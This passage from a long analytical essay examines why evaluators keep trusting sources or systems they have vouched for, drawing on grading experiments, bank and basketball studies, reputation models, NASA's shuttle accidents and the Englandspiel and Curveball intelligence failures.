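To measure the quality of the work, Angelovski and colleagues had experts grade it without knowing who had written it or hired the writer. They ran 24 sessions with 384 undergraduates in Barcelona, 120 of whom played managers. Each manager already had one employee. The manager read six applicants' answers to a ten-item personality questionnaire and recommended one applicant, who got the job. "Top management", which was actually a computer choosing at random, then gave the manager one of the five others as well.

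The three employees read a two-page business case and answered two open questions about it, such as what a company was trying to achieve with its expansion plan. There was no answer key, so the managers had to use their judgement. Each manager graded his three employees from 0 to 100, knowing who had written which answers, and the employees split €36 in proportion to their grades. Three academics experienced in marking such answers graded the same work.

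In the basic version, the manager received a fixed €12. Three variations had 30 managers each. In the first, the manager's pay depended on how highly the experts graded his employees. In the second, he answered the questions himself before grading. In the third, he earned more the closer his grades came to the experts'. Managers usually graded more generously than the experts, and the table shows by how many points.

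| Version | Employee the manager chose | Employee he passed over | Employee already there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed pay | +16.0 | +6.1 | +5.1 |
| Pay depends on employees' expert grades | +5.2 | −2.2 | +8.9 |
| Manager also does the task | +6.3 | +3.2 | +11.8 |
| Pay depends on matching the experts | +7.3 | +2.2 | +11.0 |

With fixed pay, managers clearly favoured their own choice. The experts rated the chosen and passed-over employees about equally, at 56.0 and 56.2 on average, while the managers gave them 72.0 and 62.3. Going by these averages, the chosen employee would receive about €13.00 of the €36, compared with €11.70 if the experts had set the grades.

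In the other three versions this favouritism disappeared, and managers were less generous to the person they had chosen than to the employee who was already there. They still tended to be hard on the person they had passed over, but this effect was statistically weak in two of the three versions (p = 0.064 and p = 0.075). It was clearest when managers were paid to match the experts (p = 0.010), which is odd because being hard on that person then cost them money.

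Angelovski and colleagues describe this as escalation bias in all four versions, with incentives or experience shifting it from the chosen employee to the rejected one. That reading is generous, because they tested for two different biases in each version and counted either as a success. Two of the eight tests were significant at the usual 5% level, one for favouring the chosen employee and one for penalising the rejected employee. Where they found no favouritism, it could also have been too small to detect with only 30 managers per version. The academics graded the existing employees first, which might have shifted the standard used to judge whether the others were favoured or penalised. The version published in 2016 reports three treatments, one fewer than the working paper.

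Surprisingly, among managers who did the task themselves, those whose own answers the experts graded highly departed further from the experts when grading their employees. Angelovski and colleagues suggest that doing well made these managers more confident in their hiring decisions too. However, their measure counts any departure from the experts' relative grades, including when a manager was too kind to the person they had rejected, so it doesn't show that skilled managers were more loyal to the person they had chosen.

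The employees also graded each other, and their grades are harder to reconcile with an endorsement effect than anything the managers did. With fixed pay, the employee who was already there gave the manager's choice 67.1 and the passed-over colleague 53.1, though the experts thought the two equally good. That 14-point gap is larger than the managers' own gap of 9.7. The employee had no say in the hiring, hadn't seen the questionnaires, and knew only whom the manager had picked.

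The same thing happened in the next two versions. These colleagues roughly agreed with the experts on the size of the gap only when managers were paid for accuracy. The colleagues saw the same answers as the managers and had vouched for nobody, and compared with them, the managers show no endorsement effect in the first three versions. Angelovski et al. attribute the colleagues' grades to conformity, but the colleagues could also have sensibly guessed that the manager had seen some merit in the applicant. Either way, people who know that someone has vouched for a piece of work may judge it leniently themselves, which makes them a poor standard for measuring how far the person who vouched has gone wrong.

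The experiment also differs from the reviewer's situation because nothing had gone wrong. The managers were grading ordinary answers of varying quality and had no particular reason to think they had hired badly. Angelovski and colleagues also did not observe how the managers arrived at their grades. Kramer and Maas later studied that question in work on selective attention.

### When hirers are harsher

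Morrison ran a hiring simulation online with 170 people. Nearly half had doctorates, and two-fifths were lower or middle managers. Fifty-five participants had no say in the hiring, 65 recommended the applicant who got the job, and 50 recommended someone else and were overruled. All then appraised the same employee several times. Those who had recommended the employee were no more lenient than the others, contrary to Morrison's prediction.

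She did find slight evidence that people who had been consulted rated the employee higher than the others did when he was doing well, and lower when he was doing badly. She connects this to the theory of assimilation and contrast, which holds that people underestimate small differences between a result and what they expected, and overestimate large ones. Someone who recommended an employee expects a lot of him, and so may be more disappointed than a stranger when he fails. But the people consulted included the 50 who had wanted a different applicant, and they had their own reason to be harsh.

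Another master's thesis compared supervisors, individual team members and whole teams, and found no escalation on any of its measures. The effect of being responsible for the hire sometimes depended on who was rating, for instance in recommendations about holiday, but supervisors who had made the hire were not generally kinder.

Repetition might explain why Morrison's result was the opposite of Bazerman and colleagues'. Bazerman and colleagues' business students judged a single batch of bad figures, while Morrison's participants followed the employee through five appraisals. Armstrong and colleagues cite two earlier studies in which people escalated at first but stopped when the bad news kept coming. An evaluator who has vouched for someone may excuse his first failure but turn against him after several, when she can no longer blame a bad month. None of these experiments was designed to find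 when this happens, and Morrison's result is too weak to establish that it happens at all.

There is no good pooled estimate of the effect on ratings. A 2012 meta-analysis compares explanations for escalation and introduces it as one of the most robust decision errors in organisational research, but the paper predates the failed Polish replication and concerns losing courses of action in general, not ratings. The experiments on ratings are few, most of the participants were students, and the largest favourable results come from versions in which raters lost nothing by giving a wrong rating.

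### Bad loans and basketball players

Outside the laboratory the stakes are real, but nobody assigns the choices at random, so researchers have looked for situations in which the person who made a choice leaves and someone else takes over. A bank manager who approved a loan, for example, later has to decide whether to admit that the borrower won't repay it. Staw, Barsade and Koput (1997), in *Escalation at the Credit Window*, followed 132 Californian banks over nine years and found that when senior managers left, banks went on to set aside more money for loan losses and write off more bad loans.

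This fits the idea that the managers who had approved the loans were too slow to give up on them, since their successors had the same loan book but hadn't vouched for it. But a new manager also has a good reason to write off loans quickly, because she can blame her predecessor for losses she declares in her first year but not in her third. The departing manager might have judged the loans accurately and kept quiet to protect his job. Bad loans can also get a manager dismissed, in which case some of the write-offs would have happened whoever was in charge. The study can show that decisions changed with the people making them, but not that the old managers believed in the loans.

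Professional basketball offers better records of performance. Teams in the NBA, the American league, take turns picking new players in an annual draft, and every player's points, rebounds and minutes on court are public. Staw and Hoang (1995), in *Sunk Costs in the NBA*, asked whether a team keeps using a player because it picked him early. After controlling for performance, injuries and trades, they found that players picked earlier still got more playing time and had longer careers.

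An early pick is a very public endorsement, but it is also expensive, and Staw and Hoang's title treats the draft position as a cost already paid. A team might keep playing a disappointing early pick because it has spent a lot on him, because fans want to see him, or because the people who picked him still believe in him. The coach who decides how much he plays also may not be the person who picked him.

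The team may also know something the statistics leave out. Scouts and coaches who watch a young player train may correctly judge that he will improve. They would then have picked him early and played him a lot for that reason, not out of bias.

Camerer and Weber (1999), in *The Econometrics and Behavioral Economics of Escalation of Commitment*, went back to the basketball evidence to test such explanations. After they controlled for them, draft position still predicted playing time, but less strongly than Staw and Hoang had reported. Some of what had looked like loyalty to a bad pick was therefore probably reasonable confidence in a player. The remaining effect could still partly reflect private knowledge that their controls missed. If it came only from such knowledge, it should fade over a player's career as his record reveals what the scouts had seen in him. It should also persist when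 he changes teams, even though the new team has no early pick of its own to defend.

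## What keeps the trust in place?

An evaluator can keep trusting a system after evidence emerges against it, and only some of the possible reasons depend on her having vouched for it. She may be defending her judgement or reputation, paying attention mostly to favourable evidence, or unwilling to lose something she needs. Her colleagues may leave the matter to her because she knows the case best. Or the organisation may have gradually come to see the anomaly as normal.

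### Defending one's own judgement

Staw explained escalation as self-justification, the need to keep believing that one chose well. The reviewer at the software firm thinks of herself as a careful tester, but the missing scan suggests that she approved an unsound model. Holding these conflicting beliefs causes discomfort, which psychologists call cognitive dissonance. Blaming the log relieves the discomfort, and she may never notice that this relief is why the excuse convinces her.

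Self-justification should affect her even if she recorded her approval in a notebook that nobody else would read, because she would still have an opinion of herself to protect. A successor who inherited the model would have no approval of his own to justify, so he should give the missing scan its full weight.

The experiments on ratings and investments lend some support to the self-justification explanation, but people also persist with things they never chose or judged, as most of Arkes and Blumer's students did with another company's plane. In a field study, Arkes and Blumer found that theatre customers who had paid more for their season tickets went to more plays over the next six months. They attribute such behaviour to a wish not to appear wasteful, which a person can have without having said that the plays were good. Self-justification may add to persistence but isn't necessary for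 it.

### Looking at the good news

Someone who has vouched for an employee might spend less time on his bad results. She could then correctly weigh everything she takes in and still judge him too favourably. If so, making her read all the evidence should remove the bias, and a record of where she looks should reveal it.

In *Selective Attention as a Determinant of Escalation Bias in Subjective Performance Evaluation*, Kramer and Maas (2020) used an eye-tracker to record where evaluators looked. Participants played managers who had advised either for or against an employee's promotion, and the experimenters controlled which. They then rated his performance from a report with both favourable and unfavourable measures. Managers who had advised in his favour rated him higher, but they did not give a larger share of their visual attention to the favourable measures. Managers who looked more at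 the favourable measures did not give higher ratings either.

The bias therefore probably arose when the managers interpreted the figures. But the experiment compared supporters with opponents, so some of the gap may come from opponents marking the employee down.

*The Balanced Scorecard as a strategy evaluation tool* (Panggabean, 2015), a doctoral thesis, did find a difference using eye-tracking. Sixty-six accountants judged a retail chain's trial of a new strategy, either a fitting-room service or a loyalty card. About half had chosen the strategy themselves, and the rest read that top management had chosen it. The trial's results were poor, since stores that adopted the strategy did better than the others on just one customer measure and showed no sign of a financial benefit.

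Panggabean measured how closely each accountant followed the order of the page, where 1 would mean reading it from start to finish. Among the 34 accountants who saw only the results, those who had chosen the strategy jumped around more, averaging 0.31 compared with 0.49 for the others. Those who jumped around more were also more likely to call the strategy a success. But the accountants who had chosen the strategy did not spend significantly more time on the measures tied to it.

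The other 32 accountants also received a memo from a devil's advocate, a manager whose job was to argue against the strategy. Among them, choosers and non-choosers both averaged about 0.72. The manager wrote that the strategy had made no significant difference, so the memo may have changed what the accountants looked for as well as how they looked. The sample was small, with only a 35% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. Three of the four measures tied to each strategy had not improved, so extra time on those measures would not have been spent on good news.

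People can study bad news closely and still discount it. Panggabean retells a story about Kodak from Carroll and Mui's *Billion Dollar Lessons* (2008). In 1981, Kodak's managers studied digital photography thoroughly and identified the factors that would decide how fast it spread. They took the results as support for their faith in film, and Kodak filed for bankruptcy in January 2012. Carroll and Mui chose the story because it ended badly, but it matches what Kramer and Maas found.

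Both experiments gave participants all the evidence, but a real evaluator also decides which tests to run. Wason's participants who proposed only successive even numbers read every answer they received, so eye-tracking would have shown no lapse in attention.

### Protecting a reputation

An evaluator may also know she was wrong and keep quiet about it. Kanodia, Bushman and Dickhaut built a model in which rational managers do this (*Escalation Errors and the Sunk Cost Effect*, 1989).

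A manager has to choose between two projects, only one of which suits the conditions ahead. Talented managers are more likely to know in advance which one. A manager who doesn't know has to guess, and halfway through he privately learns whether he guessed right. If he guessed wrong, switching projects would bring in more than it costs. But switching would show everyone that he hadn't known at the start. Employers would then think him less likely to be talented, and his next job would pay less.

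The manager compares what he gains by switching with what he loses in future pay. He always switches if the gain is large enough, never if it is small enough, and some of the time in between. Kanodia and colleagues show that the problem vanishes if employers can see what he knew and when, because they then learn nothing new from the switch. It also vanishes if employers are already almost certain how talented he is. It gets worse as the pay gap between talented and untalented managers grows.

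The same reasoning applies to the reviewer. Suppose half of all evaluators are good, with 80% of their endorsements right, and the other half are poor, with only 50% right. Her firm can't tell which kind she is, so it puts the chance that she is good at 50%. If she admits one error, that becomes

P(good, after one error) = (0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 0.29

If no one ever admits an error, the firm learns nothing from an evaluator's silence, and its estimate stays at 50%. If the others always admit theirs, the firm takes her silence to mean that she was right, and its estimate rises to 62%. Staying silent instead of admitting an error therefore leaves the estimate 21 percentage points higher in the first case and 33 points higher in the second, so an evaluator has more reason to hide her errors when her colleagues usually admit theirs.

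Hiding an error can be better for an evaluator's reputation than confessing it, even if the error may come out. Suppose all evaluators hide their errors and half of the hidden errors surface anyway. If an evaluator's error surfaces, the firm puts the chance that she is good at only 10%, because she also concealed it. If nothing surfaces, the firm's estimate rises to about 55%, since poor evaluators have more errors to expose. An evaluator who hides an error can therefore expect an average estimate of 32%, slightly better than the 29% she would get by confessing. If three-quarters of hidden errors surfaced, she could expect only 22% and would do better to confess.

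If a firm were already 99% sure of a reviewer, admitting an error would lower its confidence only to about 97.5%, so she would have little reason to hide the error. An intelligence officer whose career depends on a single source may have strong reason to hide one.

*Impetuous Youngsters and Jaded Old-Timers* (Prendergast and Stole, 1996) models a manager who makes a series of investment decisions on one project and wants to look like a fast learner. At first he acts on his own information more strongly than he should. Later he becomes unwilling to change his investments when new information arrives, because a big change would suggest that what he knew before was worth little. By analogy, a new reviewer might withdraw an endorsement over one odd result to look sharp, while a colleague who has defended a model for two years might ignore much stronger evidence. In Kanodia and colleagues' model,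 long service would make an error easier to admit only if it had settled everyone's opinion of the manager's talent.

Prendergast and Stole relate their results to the psychology of cognitive dissonance. An outsider who sees only the decisions would have trouble telling a manager who is protecting his reputation from one who has deceived himself. But an evaluator who recognises an error and hides it has not discounted the evidence. Her private estimate is correct, and she might give it to someone who asked in confidence. An evaluator who has convinced herself that the log is faulty would give the same answer in private as in public.

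People can also gain a reputation for honesty and loyalty by standing by a choice. In *Staying the Course*, Dorison, Umphres and Lerner (2021) had 429 people read about a chief executive who had nearly finished developing a product when a competitor launched a better one. Readers rated him higher on integrity and benevolence if he finished it than if he stopped, but only slightly higher on ability. In a second experiment, 602 people could send some of a small bonus to a player who had supposedly faced the same choice. On average, they sent 60% of it to players who had carried on and 47% to players who had stopped.

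The trust placed in people who carried on had some basis. In a third experiment, they planned to return 35% of the money they received, compared with 31% among those who stopped. An evaluator who withdraws an endorsement may therefore seem less loyal and less able, even to people with no stake in the matter.

### Needing what the source supplies

The firm's engineers may have planned their next release around the coding model. If so, everyone who depends on the release has a reason to hope the log was faulty, including people who had never heard of the reviewer's memo. That reason disappears once the firm finds an equally good model, but the reviewer still has reasons to defend her own judgement.

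The drawbacks of withdrawing a model should affect whether an evaluator withdraws it. She is discounting anomalies only if those drawbacks also make her think the model is less likely to be unsound.

NASA twice lost a space shuttle and its crew of seven to a fault it had known about for years. In 1986, hot gas escaped through the rubber O-ring seals in one of Challenger's booster rockets. In 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off Columbia's fuel tank during launch and damaged a wing. Diane Vaughan, a sociologist who was on the staff of the Columbia investigation board, compares the two accidents in *System Effects*.

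Congress funded NASA year by year, and meeting the launch schedule helped secure the money. Vaughan points out that NASA still stopped flying whenever it found a clear threat, such as a cracked fuel duct to the main engine. But it would not spend the time and money to study ambiguous problems thoroughly when the shuttle seemed to tolerate them. The need for funding did harm mainly by preventing these studies, which would have settled what the faults meant. While the faults remained ambiguous, NASA had a reason to keep flying.

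### Deferring to the people who know the case

NASA reviewed every launch at four levels, in meetings that were meant to be adversarial and open to all. According to Vaughan, the higher levels still failed to stop flights with damaged seals because they depended on the project groups for their engineering information. The engineers who worked on the boosters judged the damage safe and passed their evidence and conclusion upward, and each level based its assessment on that work. The reviews failed without anyone having to hide the problem. Everyone at the agency knew about it, but most had learned how serious it was from the people who had already accepted it.

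The people responsible for safety were no better able to catch problems. NASA's internal safety organisation got its money and authority from the agency it was supposed to check, and it couldn't run its own tests. An outside panel was independent but visited infrequently and heard about a problem only if NASA's engineers considered it serious.

Deference of this kind makes one opinion look like several. Suppose reviewers approve 90% of sound designs and 30% of unsound ones, so an approval has a likelihood ratio of 3 in favour of the design being sound. Four independent approvals would have a combined ratio of 81. If reviewers at the upper three levels only repeat the conclusion of the lowest, the four signatures still have a combined ratio of 3.

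Colleagues who defer to the evaluator who vouched for the system are also a poor standard for measuring the effect of her endorsement, as the employees in Barcelona were. Giving colleagues their own data before they hear her conclusion should prevent this.

### A gradual shift in what counts as normal

Vaughan's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) describes the "normalization of deviance", in which an organisation gradually comes to accept results that its own standards once ruled out. When O-rings were first damaged in flight at NASA, a departure from the design, engineers studied the damage, concluded that the risk was acceptable, and recorded that conclusion. The next time it happened, they compared the damage with what they had already accepted. In an interview for Retro Report's *Lessons from the Challenger Tragedy*, Vaughan says that they "continually expanded the bounds of acceptable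 risk". A second O-ring had held every time, and NASA waived the requirements that would have stopped the flights.

She describes how the engineers came to discount the warnings. Some were mixed, because a flight with damage would be followed by one with little or none, and the engineers concluded they had fixed the problem. Some seemed weak because the circumstances were so unusual that nobody expected them to recur. Eventually the damage became routine, and the engineers took its regularity as a sign that the shuttle was behaving as predicted.

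A standard can move far in this way. Suppose engineers worry only when damage exceeds the worst they have already accepted by more than 25%. If each bad flight causes 20% more damage than the one before, no flight will worry them, and after eight such increases the damage will be more than four times what they first accepted.

This mechanism depends on the order in which people see the evidence. Someone who saw all the measurements at once would compare the last with the first and be alarmed. A new engineer who learned the current standard after the sixth increase would be as calm as everyone else, even though he had never vouched for the system.

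The engineers' confidence was partly reasonable, since a safe return is some evidence of safety, but the evidence was weak. The shuttle had flown 24 times without a disaster before Challenger's last launch. Even if each flight had had a 1 in 25 chance of disaster, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row would have been about 38%.

The presidential commission that investigated Challenger put more of the blame on individuals. It found that managers tended to solve problems internally without reporting them upward, and that NASA took growing risks apparently "because they got away with it the last time". Vaughan had also expected to find misconduct, but she changed her mind after reading the original documents. Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision* quotes her conclusion that "no one was playing 'Russian roulette'". The two accounts differ over what people at NASA believed. If they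 knew the seals were dangerous and gambled, they had weighed the evidence properly and flown anyway.

The last hours before the launch are the hardest for Vaughan's account to explain. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* describes how engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, advised against launching below 53°F. Their managers overruled them under pressure from NASA, and Challenger lifted off at 36°F. The engineers had not come to see a cold launch as normal. Vaughan argues that they didn't have enough data to persuade NASA's managers, who were following the usual procedure. That may explain why the managers weren't persuaded, but the pressure to launch explains it at least as well.

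Another explanation was groupthink, in which members of a close group suppress their doubts for the sake of agreement. The magazine *Astronomy* describes it as the dominant explanation until Vaughan's book appeared. It too fits the last hours badly, because the engineers voiced their doubts. The title of Allinson's review of the book, *The "Cog in the Machine" Manifesto*, suggests a moral objection, that if an organisation produces the mistake, its members can seem no more responsible than parts of a machine. But Vaughan could be right about the cause even if the managers deserved blame.

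Columbia is some of the best evidence that vouching was not the main problem. After Challenger, the managers responsible moved to other posts or retired early. Seventeen years later, different people had come to accept the foam strikes in much the same way. A few days after Columbia was lost, the shuttle programme's manager, Ron Dittemore, held up a piece of foam and said, "We were comfortable with it." That comfort is very unlikely to have come from a wish to defend his predecessors' opinion of the O-rings.

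The Columbia case doesn't separate the effect of the shift in standards from other causes, though. NASA was still under pressure to keep to the schedule, and its safety offices still got their money from the activities they oversaw, so need and deference could have produced the same result. Both of Vaughan's cases also ended in disaster. Every shuttle mission had anomalies on many parts, and a fair test would include the ones that NASA accepted and that never hurt anyone.

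### Telling the mechanisms apart

Experimenters can distinguish some of these mechanisms by changing who knows about the endorsement, whether evaluators are rewarded for accuracy, and who judges the anomaly. The table shows the result to expect from each mechanism.

| Mechanism | Weaker if the endorsement is private? | Weaker if accuracy pays? | Found in colleagues who never vouched? |
|---|---|---|---|
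| Defending one's judgement | No | Only a little | No |
| Looking at the good news | No | Yes, if she then reads everything | Only if they share her opinion |
| Protecting a reputation | Yes | Yes, if the reward exceeds the loss | No |
| Needing the source | No | Only if the reward outweighs the need | Yes |
| Deferring to whoever knows best | Yes, since nobody else knows her view | Yes, if they can check for themselves | Yes |
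| A shift in what is normal | No | No, since people think they are accurate | Yes, if they learned the same standard |

Dorison and colleagues made the largest comparison of public and private choices in their third experiment. They told some participants that another player would see whether they carried on with the failing product, and told the rest that nobody would. Among the 1,589 people in the analysis, being seen made no detectable difference. The odds of carrying on were 5% higher in public, with a 95% confidence interval from 16% lower to 32% higher, which rules out a large effect. Dorison and colleagues suggest that people may have absorbed other people's standards so thoroughly that they follow them even when alone.

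This is weaker evidence against the reputation models than it looks, because everyone in the experiment knew that the competitor had a better product. In Kanodia and colleagues' model, managers persist only when the bad news is private, because otherwise they can't hide it. In a closer test, an evaluator would receive evidence that nobody else has, then write either a signed report or a confidential one. Kanodia and colleagues also point out that researchers should expect to document such errors only when the person's reputation is safe, either because the researchers have promised anonymity or because the events are long past.

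The effect of paying for accuracy is less clear. It ended the favouritism in the Barcelona experiment, but so did having managers answer the questions themselves before grading. The money may therefore have worked only by making them think harder about the answers.

Comparing individuals with groups has revealed even less, because the master's thesis that did so found no escalation. Changing the person in charge of a project has revealed more. Barton and colleagues found that it made a difference in a working organisation. If need alone had kept projects going, the change should have had no effect, because the organisation would have needed the project just as much. But a new decision-maker has neither a past judgement to defend nor a reputation tied to the project, so the change cannot show which of these had kept the previous decision-maker from stopping it.

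## How did intelligence services keep trusting false sources?

An intelligence officer who forwards a source's reports as reliable is vouching for someone whose claims most readers cannot check. If the source is false, the evidence against him usually arrives in pieces over months or years, and much of it goes to people who already rely on him. In each of the three cases below, a service kept using a false source after receiving such evidence. In two of them, a new officer took charge partway through, which gives a rough idea of whether the service stopped trusting the source once the person who first trusted him was gone.

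Services try to catch false sources through source validation, which means checking that a source has the access he claims, is reliable and is not under hostile control. An analyst reading the source's reports can judge whether they are consistent and technically plausible, and whether someone in the source's position could have obtained the information, but a well-prepared liar can pass all of those tests. The service also has to find out who the source is, why he is talking and whether another service is directing him.

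Checking a source is hardest in a country where the opposing service can watch every meeting. *Beautiful in Another Context* (Orleans, 2025) sets out four methods that remain available there, as described by Paul Redmond, a former head of counterintelligence at the CIA. An officer can recruit someone inside the opposing service who would know about the source, judge how valuable the source's information is, compare it with what other sources report, and study the circumstances of the case, especially how it began.

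### Englandspiel, 1942–44

Britain set up the Special Operations Executive (SOE) in 1940 to carry out sabotage and arm resistance groups in occupied Europe. In November 1941 its Dutch section parachuted a saboteur, Thijs Taconis, and a radio operator, Huub Lauwers, into the Netherlands. The Germans arrested Lauwers in March 1942 and had him keep transmitting to London under their control. They called the resulting operation the Englandspiel, or England game.

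SOE had prepared for such an arrest. *Het Englandspiel en de geheime diensten in Londen* (Becker and Becker, 2024) explains that each operator had two security checks, agreed signs to work into his messages. If the enemy caught him, he could give away the "bluff" check but had to keep the true one secret, so that London would know from its absence that he was no longer free. Lauwers left it out, and began and ended messages with the letters CAU and GHT. Even so, London told him to expect another agent, whom the Germans captured when he landed by parachute on 27 March 1942.

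The Germans then used the captured radios to arrange further arrivals. Lashmar and Staerck (1998), in *Spy fiasco cost Britain 50 agents*, drew on newly released SOE files. By April 1943 the Germans were running 18 radio links with London. SOE had sent 56 agents by that October, and the Germans had met 43 of them on landing. Eight of the 56 survived.

In 1949 a Dutch parliamentary inquiry asked why London had ignored the missing checks, and the British Foreign Office put together some reasons. It said that atmospheric interference had garbled many messages, so it was often impossible to tell whether a check was there. The system was also hard to explain to agents, and many forgot their instructions. SOE's experience in other countries suggested that a missing check proved little.

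If agents were that forgetful, a missing check deserved less weight than SOE's rules gave it. Suppose one free operator in five never used the check, and a captured operator who kept it secret never used it either. A missing check would then be five times as likely from a captured operator as from a free one, and further messages without it from the same operator would add no evidence. But several Dutch operators were leaving it out. If four did so, and free operators forget independently of one another, the omissions would be 625 times (5 × 5 × 5 × 5) as likely if all four were captured as if all four were free. Carelessness could plausibly explain all four only if it had a shared cause, such as the same bad instructor.

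Lauwers told the inquiry that his instructors had put great emphasis on the security checks. London noticed at least once that they were missing, and radioed an operator, "You ought to use your security checks". The sender had seen the anomaly but put it down to forgetfulness, and by sending the message also revealed to the Germans that there was a check they hadn't found.

The Foreign Office ended its list with a different kind of reason. It suggested that people who run secret operations abroad have a psychological resistance to the idea that the enemy has their agent, and that some had kept believing in an agent against all the evidence. The officials were trying to release as few embarrassing facts as possible, so they had no obvious motive to invent this. But the remark is about such officers in general, and nobody seems to have tested it on the Dutch section.

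Leo Marks, SOE's 22-year-old head of codes, became suspicious because the Dutch messages were too good. Operators in the field coded in a hurry while the Germans searched for their transmitters, and their mistakes often made messages unreadable. Alan Malcher's *Leo Marks head of SOE Codes and Cyphers* includes a passage in which Marks recalled realising that this had never happened with a message from the Netherlands. If free operators spoiled one message in 20, the chance of receiving 100 readable ones in a row would be about 0.6%, but German cryptographers working at a desk could easily produce them. This kind of anomaly is hard to spot because each readable message looks like good news.

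Marks also described two tests. A British operator signed off with "HH", for Heil Hitler, as German operators did, and the operator at the other end immediately answered "HH". Marks then sent a message so badly garbled that he thought only a trained cryptographer could read it, and the reply showed that someone had read it. He reported his suspicions in January 1943, and his superior told him not to discuss them with anyone else.

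The Dutch section may never have heard about this. Alan Malcher reports that the section rejected Marks's concerns, but according to another account, SOE's leaders never passed them on. If so, the section cannot have discounted them. Marks was also telling the story more than fifty years later, when everyone knew he had been right.

He is the closest the case has to a fresh evaluator, since he hadn't chosen the agents or planned their missions. But he also saw coded traffic from every country, so he knew how often operators normally made mistakes. An officer who worked only on the Netherlands would have had much less reason to find error-free messages odd.

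The section received other warnings. Lashmar and Staerck found in SOE's post-mortem that someone had raised serious doubts about the network as early as July 1942, and that the section's head had ignored them. The post-mortem also criticised a "failure when suspicion had once been aroused to test suspicions". In May 1943 an SOE memo still listed 62 resistance cells in the Netherlands, with about 420 men ready for action.

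Outsiders eventually made SOE confront the problem. The air force noticed that its planes reached their Dutch drop zones unopposed but came under fire on the way home, and it suspended the flights after May 1943. On 23 June the Secret Intelligence Service (SIS, or MI6) received a telegram reporting that the Germans had arrested eight SOE parachutists. SOE investigated, but according to Becker and Becker it mainly cast doubt on the telegram's source. In August two captured agents, Pieter Dourlein and Ben Ubbink, escaped from prison and sent word through Switzerland. A second investigation, in which SIS and the security service MI5 took part, established that something was badly wrong.

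Dourlein and Ubbink reached London in February 1944. By then the Germans had sent a false message saying that the two men had changed sides, and the British locked them up in Brixton prison. On 1 April the Germans ended the deception themselves with a mocking telegram to the heads of the Dutch section.

#### Incompetence, rivalry or loyalty to the agents

*Mission not accomplished* (Judd, 2002) reviews the official history by M.R.D. Foot, who had full access to the surviving papers. Foot gives plenty of evidence of ordinary incompetence. SOE's instructors knew little about conditions in the Netherlands and trained many agents badly. Its leaders were mostly thinking about other countries, but still pressed for results from people who were poorly equipped to deliver them.

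The economist Hugh van der Mandele, citing Foot, notes that other SOE sections also missed signs that the Germans had captured their radios. This makes the Dutch section look less unusual, but it doesn't count against an endorsement effect, because officers in the other sections had also vouched for their agents. Carelessness peculiar to SOE cannot be the whole explanation, because the Germans made the same mistake on a larger scale. Judd points out that every German agent sent to Britain ended up dead or under British control, and that the Germans never found out.

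Incompetence also does not easily explain what happened next. SOE began again with new agents, and the Germans caught two of them. According to The Independent's *Thursday Book*, a review of Marks's memoir, London correctly recognized their deliberate mistakes as warnings. Staff could therefore read the warning signs once they expected agents to be captured. But any evaluator would have been more alert by then, whether or not she had vouched for the first agents.

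Rivalry gave SOE a reason to hide bad news. Rotman's *Chef de Codage* describes how the established intelligence services disliked the newcomer and worked against it in government. Becker and Becker report that SOE's survival was twice in doubt, and SIS tried to use the Dutch disaster to absorb it. Rivalry may also have made SOE more likely to disbelieve the telegram of June 1943, which came through SIS. But it doesn't explain why the section kept sending agents. An officer who secretly knew that the Germans were waiting could have stopped the flights without admitting anything, by blaming the weather or a shortage of aircraft. The officers in charge must have believed that the network was real, unless they were willing to send their agents to their deaths.

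Some Dutch writers have argued that Britain sacrificed the agents to deceive Germany about its invasion plans. The jurist Jo Wolters gave this theory its most careful defence in 2003. Becker and Becker reject the theory because no established fact supports it, and Foot rejects it too.

Major Charles Blizard led the section during the vital period, and Major Seymour Bingham succeeded him before the collapse. Bingham hadn't made the early decisions, but the flights continued under him. Either trust in the agents no longer depended on Blizard having vouched for them, or Bingham had come to share responsibility by sending more agents.

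### Curveball, 2000–04

In early 2000 the German intelligence service began passing on the claims of an Iraqi émigré, whom the Americans code-named Curveball. He said he had worked on a secret programme to make biological weapons in mobile factories. The Germans would not let American officers question him, so they debriefed him themselves and sent the results to Defense HUMINT, the branch of US military intelligence that collects information from human sources. He eventually produced about 100 reports on the mobile factories.

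Nobody in Washington had validated the source. Defense HUMINT saw its role as passing on reports, and held that a source was validated if the analysts believed his reports. Analysts at the CIA's centre for weapons intelligence examined the reports and found them detailed, technically plausible and consistent with earlier information, but they could not tell whether he had been where he said he had.

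The first anomalies concerned Curveball's behaviour. He claimed to have survived an accident that killed several colleagues, and in May 2000 an American officer met him so that doctors could look for signs of exposure or vaccination. The medical result was inconclusive. But Curveball spoke excellent English, although the Germans had said that he spoke none, and he appeared to have a terrible hangover. By early 2001 the Germans were describing him as "out of control" and couldn't find him. The analysts took this as evidence that he was unstable. Each sign was only weak evidence that he was lying, since an honest source could also be unstable or drink heavily.

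The next anomaly came in 2001, when two foreign services pointed out that images of the site he had described showed a wall across the path the mobile factories supposedly used. The analysts set this aside because it didn't fit the rest of his account, which seemed plausible. They also suggested that Iraq might have put up a temporary wall to fool American satellites.

Iraq did have a history of deceiving inspectors, and American intelligence had been wrong about its weapons in 1991, so the suggestion that the wall was temporary was a reasonable guess. Analysts could also have tested it by looking for images without the wall. But they used deception to explain other failures to find evidence too. When satellites did not show mobile equipment where another source had said it was, the analysts assumed that Iraq was hiding it. A CIA memo to a senior policymaker treated years of fruitless searches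 by United Nations inspectors as a sign that the factories were "well hidden", and by that reasoning no failed search could be evidence that the factories did not exist.

In April 2002 another foreign service that received Curveball's reports told the CIA it was inclined to believe much of what he said because of the technical detail. It also reported inconsistencies and said that some of his behaviour reminded its officers of fabricators. The service had stronger doubts than the CIA's analysts, but it too continued to back him officially.

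In October 2002, American intelligence agencies declared in a joint estimate that Iraq had mobile factories for biological weapons, citing several sources. Two of these had supplied only one report each. Defense HUMINT had declared a third a fabricator that May, but it had not recalled his reports or attached the warning to them, so analysts had to remember it. An analyst who used his reporting again may have failed to connect it with the warning, rather than discounted the warning.

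#### The argument in December

Around the same time, the head of the CIA division that dealt with the German service had lunch with one of its representatives and asked for access to Curveball. By the division head's account, the representative said that Curveball was crazy, had had a nervous breakdown and might be a fabricator, and that the German service would publicly deny this to avoid embarrassment. The division head passed the remarks on but thought them "no big deal", because he assumed that plenty of other evidence supported the estimate.

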